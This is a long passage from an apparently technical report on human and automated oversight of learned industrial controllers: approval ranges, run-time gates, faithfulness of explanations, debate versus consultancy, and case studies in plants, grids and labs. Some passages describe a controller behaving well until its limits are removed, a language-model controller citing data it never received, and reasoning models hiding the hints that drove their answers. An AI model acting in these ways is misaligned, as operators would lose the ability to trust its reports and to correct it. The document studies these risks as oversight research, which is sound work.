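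The simplest solution is to freeze the installed policy, retrain a copy and approve each new version separately. Alternatively, the judge could approve a range within which the policy may change. Similarly, the EU AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the developer specified in the original one.

The range has to be measured from the approved version. If each update may instead change an action by 0.1 from the previous version, three updates could lower the action at x = 2 from 0.6 to 0.3. The reactor could then reach 2.05, even with clean pipes.

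### Policies that behave differently under test

A controller can recognise a test using only ordinary sensor data. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing engine software that detected emissions tests from signals such as the steering wheel's position. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only during tests. People had written it for this purpose, and measurements on ordinary roads helped to expose it.

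A policy without memory always gives the same action for the same measurements, so engineers can test it on recorded plant data and see how it would act on the same data live. A policy with memory is harder to test because its actions can also depend on small clues collected over time. It could detect from the plant's response that its authority is limited, and behave well until the engineers remove the limit. A proof covering every input and memory state would rule this out, but such proofs are practical only for small networks. The owner should therefore keep the gate in place after the policy has full authority and continue comparing the policy's actions with those from the tests.

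### When a new approval is necessary

The structure of the safety case shows what to re-examine after a change, so the judge does not have to start again each time. For the reactor, the conditions could be these:

| Event | Immediate response | What the judge re-examines |
|---|---|---|
| The monthly cooling test gives less than 0.41 | The old loop takes over | The effect of cooling |
| Developers retrain the policy | The approved version stays in control | The network's actions, and the objective if it changed |
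| Engineers replace or move the thermometer | The old loop takes over | The thermometer's error |
| The plant switches to a new catalyst or feed | The policy's authority falls to a = 0.1 | The growth rate, the disturbances and the effect of cooling |
| The gate corrects the policy more often than during commissioning | The policy's authority falls to a = 0.1 | All four sub-claims |

The owner should set these thresholds before installation, because once the policy is saving money, there will be pressure to explain away a bad test result.

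## Explaining numeric actions to operators in words

Operators still ask why a policy acts as it does after it has been approved. If it sets the cooling to 0.2 at x = 1, for example, a language model can give them a fluent explanation within seconds, soon enough to help them judge a setpoint or review the log after a shift.

People use the word "explanation" for three different things:

- An account describes what computed the action: "The upstream sensor shows a colder feed coming, and the network cools less when that happens."
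- A justification gives grounds for thinking the action is good: "The deviation will be at most 1.05 in one second, and the colder feed will then lower it without using water."
- A story merely persuades: "The controller is balancing efficiency and stability, as an experienced operator would."

Operators deciding whether to accept one setpoint mainly need a justification, which can be sound even if it has nothing to do with how the network works. Anyone who wants to know what the policy will do tomorrow needs an account of how the network works, which can be true even if the action is bad. A story serves neither purpose, but it can be hard to tell from a justification or an account just by reading it.

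### A test of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it describes what really determined the action. Researchers can test this by asking operators to predict the controller's behaviour:

1. They show an operator the measurements, the action and the explanation.
2. They change one measurement and ask what the controller would do.
3. They run the controller on the changed measurements and compare.
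4. They repeat the test with operators who saw no explanation. Only the improvement over this group counts in the explanation's favour.

Suppose the reactor's policy follows two rules from the decision tree, u = 0.2x for a colder feed and u = 0.7x otherwise. If the researchers change the sensor reading from colder to normal while x stays at 1, the action rises from 0.2 to 0.7. An operator who has read both rules can predict this exactly. An operator given only the account above could expect cooling to increase but not know by how much, and one given only the story would have no reason to expect any change.

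The changed measurements must be physically possible. In a power grid, for example, voltages at neighbouring points move together, so changing only one may produce a state that can't occur. Passing the test also doesn't make an action good, since a policy that never cools is very easy to predict.

### Reasons from active constraints

Predictive control can give true reasons because the program compares alternatives explicitly. Suppose a neighbouring unit has reserved most of the cooling water, which limits the reactor to u ≤ 0.2. The controller minimises the one-second cost from the debate example, the square of the next deviation plus half the square of the action. At x = 1 it faces these options:

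| Action | Predicted cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | Allowed, but costs 9 per cent more than 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.9225 | Chosen |
| 0.3 | 0.855 | Exceeds the water limit |
| 0.7 | 0.735 | Exceeds the water limit, but would otherwise be best |
| 1 | 0.8025 | Exceeds the water limit |

A constraint is active if it holds the action at its limit. Here the water limit is active and the safe set is not. An honest explanation could read: "The reactor gets 0.2 because that is all the water it may use. Another 0.1 would lower the cost by 7 per cent. Full cooling would lower it by 13 per cent, but the neighbouring unit has reserved that water." The solver also computes a Lagrange multiplier for the limit, here 0.75 per unit of cooling, which estimates how much a small increase in the limit would lower the cost, without another search.

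This explanation passes the prediction test because an operator who knows the limit and the cost function can work out that the action stays at 0.2 for any deviation above about 0.29, and would rise to 0.7 at x = 1 if the neighbour released the water. In a large plant, dozens of constraints may be active at once, and their shadow prices can depend on each other.

In a power grid, the rejected alternative often has a cost in euros. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmark tasks designed with grid operators, treats switching connections inside a substation as almost free, whereas changing generators' planned output costs money for fuel and compensation. A controller could therefore explain a switching action by naming the line that would otherwise overload and the cost of relieving it another way. For example, cutting 40 megawatts for two hours at 60 euros per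 megawatt-hour would cost 4,800 euros.

### Reconstructing the reasons of a learned policy

A learned policy outputs an action without a list of constraints and rejected alternatives, so engineers have to reconstruct the reasons for the action. The most common method is feature attribution, which assigns each measurement a share of the action according to its influence. SHAP, a widely used version, adds the measurements in every possible order and averages the change each one causes.

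For the two-rule policy at x = 1 with a colder feed, the attribution starts from a reactor at its target with a normal feed, where the action is 0. Adding the temperature first raises the action to 0.7, and adding the feed then lowers it to 0.2. In the other order, the feed changes nothing and the temperature adds 0.2. The averages are +0.45 for the temperature and −0.25 for the feed. They are calculated correctly and add up to the action of 0.2, but they fail the prediction test. An operator who removes the feed's −0.25 will predict an action of 0.45 with a normal feed, when the policy would choose 0.7.

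*XRL-LLM* (Jadhav, Sevak and Bui, 2026) applied this method to a learned voltage controller on a simulated grid with 33 connection points. The controller used 37 measurements to choose among nine actions, such as switching on a capacitor bank. SHAP identified the most influential measurements, and GPT-4o-mini turned them into text using a description of the grid and its voltage limits.

To test faithfulness, Jadhav and colleagues re-solved the grid's equations under different loads, so that every changed state was physically possible. They then checked whether changing the most influential measurement changed the action, and report a score of 0.81 under critical loading. This check is sensible for nine separate actions but would be too easy for a valve, because almost any change in a measurement moves a continuous action slightly, so the explanation should also predict how much the action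 will change.

Reward decomposition splits the predicted reward into parts. For example, the reward in *RL2Grid* has separate terms for keeping the grid running, avoiding overloads and limiting costs. In the reactor, choosing 0.2 instead of 0.7 lowers the water penalty from 0.245 to 0.02 but raises the temperature penalty from 0.49 to about 0.90. An operator can see which goal the policy is sacrificing, although a learned policy's estimates of these parts may be wrong.

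*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson et al., 2020) tested reward decomposition on 124 people watching an AI agent play a strategy game. Only participants who saw both the reward parts and a map of what the agent was attending to understood the agent significantly better than those who saw no explanations. Seeing both was also mentally demanding, and in some situations these participants were the worst at predicting the agent's next action.

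A contrastive explanation tells the operator why the policy chose 0.2 and not 0.7, for example by naming the nearest situation in which it would have chosen 0.7. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa et al., 2021) tested two kinds of contrastive explanation with an AI adviser for people managing diabetes. Rule-based explanations slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Neither kind improved their decisions, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

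Language-model summaries are the easiest to read, but they aren't necessarily faithful. In the voltage study, another language model gave the summaries 4.13 out of 5, 33.7 per cent more than it gave text from a fixed template. These grades don't measure whether the summaries would have helped an operator make better decisions.

When the language model is itself the controller, the reason it gives for an action can be made up. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, asked GPT-4o to warm their miniature greenhouse from 28.4 to 31 degrees, using records of an earlier experiment as a guide. The query for those records failed, but the model still cited "historical data" in its rationale for setting the heater to 75 per cent and switching on the fan, which cools the greenhouse. The log of database queries revealed the error, but an operator who read only the rationale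 would have missed it.

A written rationale can also omit the real reason for an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows why engineers should test a rationale before relying on it.

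### Studies with operators and controllers

The most realistic study comes from TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Its GridOptions tool proposes ways to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours and shows evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested the tool with all eight of its users, who are senior operators (*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, 2025).

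The operators worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Their average success score was 90 out of 100, and nobody failed a task, although some needed help. Trust was more moderate, at 69 out of 100. The three operators who rated their workload found it minimal. This is good evidence that operators can use the tool, but it doesn't show that they make better decisions with it, because there was no comparison group and the tool never gave poor advice during the test.

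The study received funding from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, another of the project's papers, recommends introducing such systems gradually so that operators can learn and develop trust. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project has drawn up an evaluation plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. The plan covers workload and trust, and its simulated failures and cyberattacks could reveal more about poor advice than the TenneT test did.

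In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues had 92 volunteers handle three safety-related events in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Four groups used different combinations of alarm displays and procedures, with the procedures given on paper, on a screen or by an AI system. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an AI panel for such a simulator. The panel names the cause of a predicted failure and gives the exact value to set, much like a learned controller's numeric action.

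The group with paper procedures and prioritised alarms rated its procedures slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs. Amazu and colleagues left the analysis of actual performance for later work, so these ratings are little evidence of whether the AI's numbers led to better control.

Air traffic control is a close substitute, since controllers also make urgent decisions from instrument readings. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system with and without a heat map explaining its suggestions. The participants were 11 experts and 10 students near the end of their training. The heat map reduced their mental workload, measured from brain activity, and made both groups more willing to use the system, but that willingness doesn't show that they could spot bad advice.

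*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* measured how well thirty people diagnosed technical anomalies with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy, once with explanations and once without. They performed better with explanations, and had more trust and confidence. The study had only about ten people at each level of accuracy, too few to show whether explanations help as much when the agent is often wrong.

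### When explanations increase over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, so more trust alone does not meet it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, tested an AI adviser that combined several types of data. People given only an overall recommendation followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8 per cent of trials. Adding a separate recommendation for each type of data raised this to 63.1 per cent, adding explanations raised it to 63.9, and adding both raised it to 66.9. People followed the advice more often, but they did not get better at telling when it was wrong.

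Participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. If the four groups were equally large, the AI's accuracy works out to about 75 per cent, so someone who accepted all of its advice would have scored higher than any of the groups. Participants rejected too much correct advice, but they also relied too heavily on the AI when it was wrong, accepting about 61 per cent of its incorrect advice.

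*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which over 1,500 people were more likely to accept an AI's decisions if it explained them, even when the decisions were wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong suggestions about tutoring misled people whether they came as labels, highlighted text or written reasoning. Professional tutors resisted wrong suggestions better than online participants in most formats, but the two groups did not differ significantly when shown written reasoning alone.

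Explanations can still help people who have little other information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive texts, a task people did poorly without help. All three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. Operators facing an unfamiliar fault may be in a similar position, but they would also find it harder to notice a false explanation.

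Explanations take time to read and check. The 2025 review also describes a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed responses and reduced satisfaction. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that pilots would not trust an AI blindly but also objected to checking every recommendation. In related experiments, over-reliance grew with repeated use. Operators may therefore be less prepared for a controller's first serious mistake if they have followed its good advice for a year.

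### One-sided advice and a second system

When the system that chose an action also explains it, the explanation is one-sided because it is meant to support that action. Oversight researchers use a similar arrangement, called consultancy, as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question the adviser but hears no opponent.

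*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared debate with consultancy, using human debaters and judges. The judges answered questions about long stories they could not read in full. They were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter. Carro and colleagues likewise found that a debate helped people and a single AI adviser did not.

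Results with AI judges are more mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the adviser's answer was assigned at random. Compared with a judge that answered alone, debate helped mainly when the debaters could read a text the judge could not.

Showing operators both sides may not be enough if the same system writes them. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that giving reasons for both possible answers did not improve decisions more than showing only the AI's confidence. An independent critic could add information that the controller's explanation leaves out, such as a recent maintenance record. One critique may be enough, since rebuttals added nothing measurable in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

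These experiments used texts, code and general knowledge, and many of them gave the judge a wrong answer half the time. A good controller is wrong far less often, so false alarms matter more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed setpoints are bad. With a critic's help, the operator rejects 30 of them but also 95 of the 950 good ones. The critic is worth having only if a bad setpoint does more than about three times as much harm as a needless rejection. This is likely when a bad setpoint can ruin a batch and the old setpoint is a safe alternative, but less likely when the decision affects only a little cooling water.

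### Sentences that can be checked

If operators can check each sentence of an explanation, they don't have to judge how convincing it is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls an AI system's success verifiable only if evidence outside the model's account can confirm it. A controller's justification can meet this standard if each sentence refers to a measurement, a constraint or a prediction with a time limit.

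Suppose the reactor's supervisor wants to raise the setpoint from 0.3 to 0.8 and hold it for ten minutes, because "running hotter saves cooling water". The claim sounds sensible. A checkable version could look like this:

| Sentence | Type | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The deviation has averaged 0.3 over the past ten minutes. | Measurement | Read the log now |
| The new setpoint is within ±1.5, and the change is no more than 0.5. | Constraint | Compare the numbers now |
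| After ten seconds, the deviation will stay between 0.57 and 1.03. | Prediction | Watch the thermometer |
| The average cooling action will fall below 0.03. | Prediction | Read the log after ten minutes |

Only the fourth sentence is false. The reaction runs faster when hot, so holding the reactor at 0.8 takes more cooling, about 0.08 on average compared with 0.03 before. A program can check all four sentences and alert the operator only to the false one, which avoids the burden the pilots objected to. The supervisor then restores the old setpoint, having wasted ten minutes' worth of extra water.

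Predictions must be specific enough to be proven wrong. "The reactor will stay in its safe set" would be true of almost any setpoint the program allows. A claim that a setpoint of 0.8 uses less water than 0.3 is harder to check if the feed changes during those ten minutes. Engineers can alternate between the two setpoints over several hours and compare average water use. They can also record how often the controller's predictions come true, separately for ordinary operation and for conditions near a limit.

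An explanation can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. The agents in the sepsis experiment could similarly choose which measurements to cite. A critic can supply the missing sentence in the same form. If the critic predicts that the new setpoint will make the valve reverse direction more than 200 times in the next hour, the operator can check this by counting the reversals in the log.

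## Which method suits which decision in a plant, a grid and a laboratory

Operators can let the log settle a claim about a setpoint because they have ten minutes to spare and can restore the old setpoint if the claim is false. Many other decisions in the same plant allow neither. Five questions help to find an oversight method for each decision:

1. How long is it until the deadline? If it is less than a few seconds, only a program can check the action before it takes effect.
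2. Can anyone undo the effect? If so, the plant can try the action and let the result be the judge.
3. Does a trustworthy model exist? If so, a simulator can be the judge.
4. Can a program check a certificate in time? If so, it doesn't matter who proposed the action.
5. Can people put the decision into words? A debate needs claims that an opponent can attack and a judge can check.

Raising the example reactor's setpoint from 0.3 to 0.8 gets a favourable answer to all five questions. Suppose the reactor also has a tank of inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction and ruins the batch. If the cooling fails, the inhibitor has to go in within seconds and cannot be removed. That leaves no time for a debate, but engineers can debate a rule in advance, such as injecting the inhibitor whenever x exceeds 2, and have a simple program apply it. One slow decision about a rule can then replace many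 fast decisions, provided the engineers foresee the situation.

### Learned control in chemical plants

A learned controller has run part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for more than four years, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the controller's supplier, Yokogawa. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation tower. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control had not achieved this, so ENEOS now uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to adjust both valves.

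The policy learned in a simulator built from plant data. Engineers sent it back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. In early 2022 it controlled the valves for 35 days without a manual takeover or a substandard product. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after a field test of almost a year. Fixed rules limit its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch it off.

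The operators first reacted much like those at the reactor's cooling valve. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking if they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. ENEOS could let it continue because the operators could watch the tower's level and return to ordinary control if something went wrong. The companies involved reported that steam use was about 40 per cent lower than under manual control, but this doesn't show how the policy would compare with a better conventional controller.

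Yokogawa (2025) describes a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated agents control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. The agents trained in a simulator, took over the process in three phases, and work within the plant's existing safety functions. In initial results, the process used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases. These are again the supplier's figures, published before the detailed evaluation was complete.

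Other companies give AI only an advisory role. In Singapore, Evonik and Imubit (2026) are testing models that track the life of a catalyst, while operators make every adjustment. At two other Evonik sites, in Germany and Belgium, models recommend operating conditions within seconds, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. The models are fast because Evonik ran more than a million simulations beforehand, which is one way to make a slow simulator useful as a judge. Steam use in one process fell by an average of 6 per cent after operators got the tool, although a before-and-after comparison can't prove the tool caused the drop.

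An early warning can also give operators more time to decide. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that a system at a Texas refinery forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. That would be enough time to read a short debate about how to respond, unless some of the warnings came much closer to the alarm.

### Cooling in data centres and hotels

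Cooling is a good early use for learned control because controllers can work in steps of several minutes and thermometers soon reveal a mistake. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes a system that directly controls cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions and picks the best remaining one that meets its safety constraints. The local control system then checks that action against its own constraints, much like a run-time gate, and operators can return to conventional control at any time.

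It isn't clear that this system uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) omits it because no public source confirms the type of controller. The survey includes live experiments in two commercial buildings, where a learned agent recommended setpoints and returned control to the existing rules when none of its actions was safe.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a policy in a large commercial data centre in China. They trained it on the centre's records, without a simulator. In a room with 11 cooling units, the policy sets 22 values at a time, a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit. The data centre's operator commissioned it in stages, letting it control four units at first, then six, and finally all of them.

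Over 2,000 hours, Zhan and colleagues found no violations of the safety limits. The cooling units' energy use fell by 14 to 21 per cent relative to that of the servers. The largest saving comes from comparing a day in November with a few hours in May, so the season may explain part of it. On a small test rig with a stricter temperature limit, two other learning methods saved energy but let the air get too warm.

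The policy in *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) proposes valve positions for 104 hotel cooling units every five minutes. It runs only in shadow mode and has not yet moved any valves. Once it takes control, a fixed program will limit each change to 10 percentage points per cycle, so closing a valve from 60 to 35 per cent open will take at least three cycles.

Their project also shows how a model can fail the third question. Ali and colleagues first built a simulator from the building's records. In those records, valves tended to be open when rooms were hot, because the old controller opened them in response to heat. On some units, the simulator reproduced this pattern instead of the cooling effect of an open valve. The researchers eventually dropped the simulator and now train the policy on recorded data.

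The results are judged using a separate formula that estimates how much energy the old control would have used on a given day. The formula is fitted only to days when the old control was running, and the policy has no influence on it. At another hotel, the formula predicted total energy use over 46 days to within 0.07 per cent. The formula can show whether the policy saves energy over weeks, but not whether a particular valve move was right.

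Savings published for one site may not predict savings at another. Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as at an early stage. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which draws on a deployment in a research factory, predicts further technical, organisational and economic difficulties in production plants.

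### A valve move, a setpoint and a production plan

Which method fits depends on how often the controller acts, not on the type of equipment. Operators moved the ENEOS valves only every 15 minutes, so if the policy works at a similar pace, a judge could review each move as it would a setpoint change. A valve in an ordinary flow loop may move every second. A gate can check moves that fast, but debate can contribute only during training or when engineers approve the controller.

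A setpoint change usually allows at least a minute for review, and operators can often reverse it. A program should first check that the setpoint is within its limits. A digital twin can then predict the effect, if engineers have compared it with the plant under similar conditions. One independent critique can add what the twin leaves out, such as a plan to take a pump out of service at noon.

A production plan might determine which of two grades of rubber a plant makes next week. The planners have days to decide, but the plant cannot recover feedstock once it is used. They can split part of the plan into claims that a program can check, such as stock levels and running costs. Other parts rest on assumptions, such as that a customer will take 200 tonnes or that a catalyst will last until the next shutdown. A critic can challenge those assumptions with an order book or a maintenance record,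 so decomposition and debate suit the plan better than a simulator alone.

### Switching connections in a grid

Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing the grid's topology, meaning how its parts connect. Disconnecting a line or splitting a substation reroutes power and costs almost nothing, whereas generators must be paid to change their output. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, consider this option underused, because conventional optimization struggles with the number of possible configurations. A single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations in the larger benchmark grids of Marchesini and colleagues.

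In 2019, the French grid operator RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions to test whether learned controllers could help run a grid. The controllers run a simulated grid in five-minute steps and try to prevent a blackout. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared several controllers on a small grid with 14 substations over four simulated weeks. Without intervention, the grid survived 10.5 per cent of that time on average. A learned policy combined with expert rules raised this to 91.8 per cent. A tree search, which simulates sequences of switching actions before choosing one, reached 98.4 per cent.

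The search still reached about 90 per cent without guidance from a learned policy or value function, so simulation accounted for much of its success. The 98.4 per cent figure is somewhat optimistic, because it averages the best point of each of four training runs. The controller also planned with the simulator used to score it. OperAItor's digital twin had a similar advantage, which a twin of a real plant would not have.

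Simulation is fast enough for these decisions. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, used a grid with 36 substations and 66,978 possible actions. A program that simulated the candidate actions one step ahead took 184 milliseconds per time step on average. Their own method, which acts only when a line is close to its limit and considers a shortlist of 512 actions, took less than a millisecond and earned 94.6 per cent as much reward as that program. These averages may include many quiet steps, so an emergency decision could take longer, but five minutes is more than 1,600 times as long as 184 milliseconds.

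If one switching action is enough, a simulator can try every possible action, and a debate about which is best is unnecessary. But this grid has about 2.2 billion pairs of actions, and simulating them all at the same speed would take more than an hour and a half. In a debate, Alice could name one pair, and Bob could name a better one or a possible fault that would overload the grid after Alice's change. The judge would then have to simulate only the cases they named. Bob could also raise matters outside the simulation. Marchesini and colleagues note, for example, that experts disagree about how often equipment can switch safely without wearing out.

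Topology control suits simulation and debate because its actions are distinct and easy to name, operators can usually reverse them, and a moderate overload heats a line over minutes, which leaves time for both methods. Frequency and voltage control lack these advantages. Inverters adjust their output continuously within milliseconds, nearly equal adjustments have nearly equal effects, and the result depends on neighbouring devices whose software may be secret.

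The two kinds of control also affect each other. The competition's simulator calculates steady power flows, so it cannot show whether a switching action would start an oscillation. Operators would need a separate stability check before using advice tested in it on a real grid. The benchmark results also don't show how people would use such advice. In TenneT's GridOptions trial, which is closer to practice, the operators still made every choice.

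### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory combines robots and instruments with an AI system that chooses experiments based on earlier results. Some of the laboratory's decisions are as fast as any in a plant. For example, an atomic force microscope adjusts the height of its needle thousands of times a second while it scans a sample. A simple feedback loop with fixed limits can do this, so the AI system only needs to choose the scan's settings. The choice of the next sample can wait minutes or days.

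Laboratories run experiments largely because nobody has a fully trustworthy model of what the results will be. A poor choice of experiment usually wastes only a sample and some time, so people can test competing predictions directly. Suppose Alice predicts that an additive will raise the yield of a reaction from 60 to 70 per cent, and Bob predicts no change. If each run takes ten minutes, the laboratory's robots can settle the question in an hour or two, and a long debate would waste effort. Debate is more useful when an experiment takes weeks or uses up a scarce sample.

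An experimental result is only as reliable a check as the measurement and its interpretation. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made dozens of new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the automated analysis was unreliable and that none of the compounds was new. A laboratory can reduce the risk of error by checking the most surprising results with a second method or a human reviewer. It should also repeat the experiment that gave the best result, because that result is probably an overestimate.

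Zhu and Cai, whose review covers work up to August 2026, conclude that self-driving laboratories are feasible within set bounds but have not been shown to be reliable when left unattended. Published experiments provide little evidence about rare hazards or whether a system would work with other instruments. Zhu and Cai suggest that a system restricted to approved procedures, behind interlocks, may deserve more trust than one with broad access to computer networks. They would extend a system's authority only where evidence shows that it can detect failures and recover safely.

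Giving AI agents broad access to equipment is becoming easier. Zhu and Cai describe Anthropic's August 2026 preview of a Model Hardware Standard, a software layer through which AI agents could find and operate many kinds of programmable device. A common interface saves the work of connecting each instrument separately, but it doesn't make an experiment safer.

For hazardous steps, checking the result comes too late, because if a robot heats a mixture that explodes, the laboratory learns of the danger only after the damage. A list of approved procedures prevents this for known reactions. Before a person approves a new procedure, a critic could search for accidents with similar chemicals, and either side could ask for a test on a few milligrams behind a shield.

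With a small test, overseers can again judge a proposal by its result, but only at that scale. If a vessel is ten times as large in every direction, the reaction releases 1,000 times as much heat, but the surface that removes it is only 100 times as large. A mixture that stayed cool in the test could therefore overheat in production.

### When no method fits

For some decisions, nearly every question has an unfavourable answer. During an unfamiliar cascading failure in a grid, an AI system might propose disconnecting a whole region within seconds. The people there would lose power at once, and operators might need hours to restore it. The model of the grid may be wrong in these conditions. A gate would have no safe fallback, because keeping the region connected could be just as dangerous.

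A new reaction that suddenly overheats in a laboratory presents a similar problem. Adding cold solvent slows some reactions but makes others more violent, and nobody may know which kind this is. For now, the best option is to prevent such decisions from arising, by keeping larger reserves in the grid and using smaller quantities in the laboratory. Fixed automatic protection is the next best because engineers can test it in advance, although the defences in the Iberian blackout were designed for a different emergency.

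The table applies the five questions to eleven decisions. Its recommendations of debate are inferences from theory and from experiments with text, because direct tests on such decisions are lacking.

| Decision | Method that fits | Why the others fail |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a valve or adjusting an instrument in a fast loop | Run-time gate with a certified fallback | People and language models are too slow |
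| Changing a setpoint | Fixed limits, then a digital twin and one critique | A safety certificate doesn't show whether the setpoint is a good one |
| Choosing next week's production plan | Decomposition, with debate about the assumptions | A simulator can't confirm orders, and the result comes after the plant has used the feedstock |
| Installing a retrained controller | Debated safety case and commissioning in stages | A gate can't judge the objective, and a simulator may share the training's errors |
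| Dispatching generators | Price certificate, if costs are convex, plus a network check | A debate would be about tiny differences in output |
| Switching grid connections | Simulation, with debate about combinations of actions | People can't compare so many options, and no short proof shows which is best |
| Setting an inverter's response to voltage | Certificate before installation | A judge can't review each response in milliseconds |
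| Disconnecting a region during an unfamiliar cascade | None | There is no time for debate, no reliable model and no safe fallback |
| Choosing the next routine experiment | The experiment's result | No model is good enough, and a debate may cost more than the experiment |
| Approving a new hazardous procedure | Debate before human approval, then a small contained test | The result at full scale comes too late, and existing rules may not cover the hazard |
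| Responding when an unknown reaction overheats | None | Nobody can predict the effect in time, and every response could make it worse |
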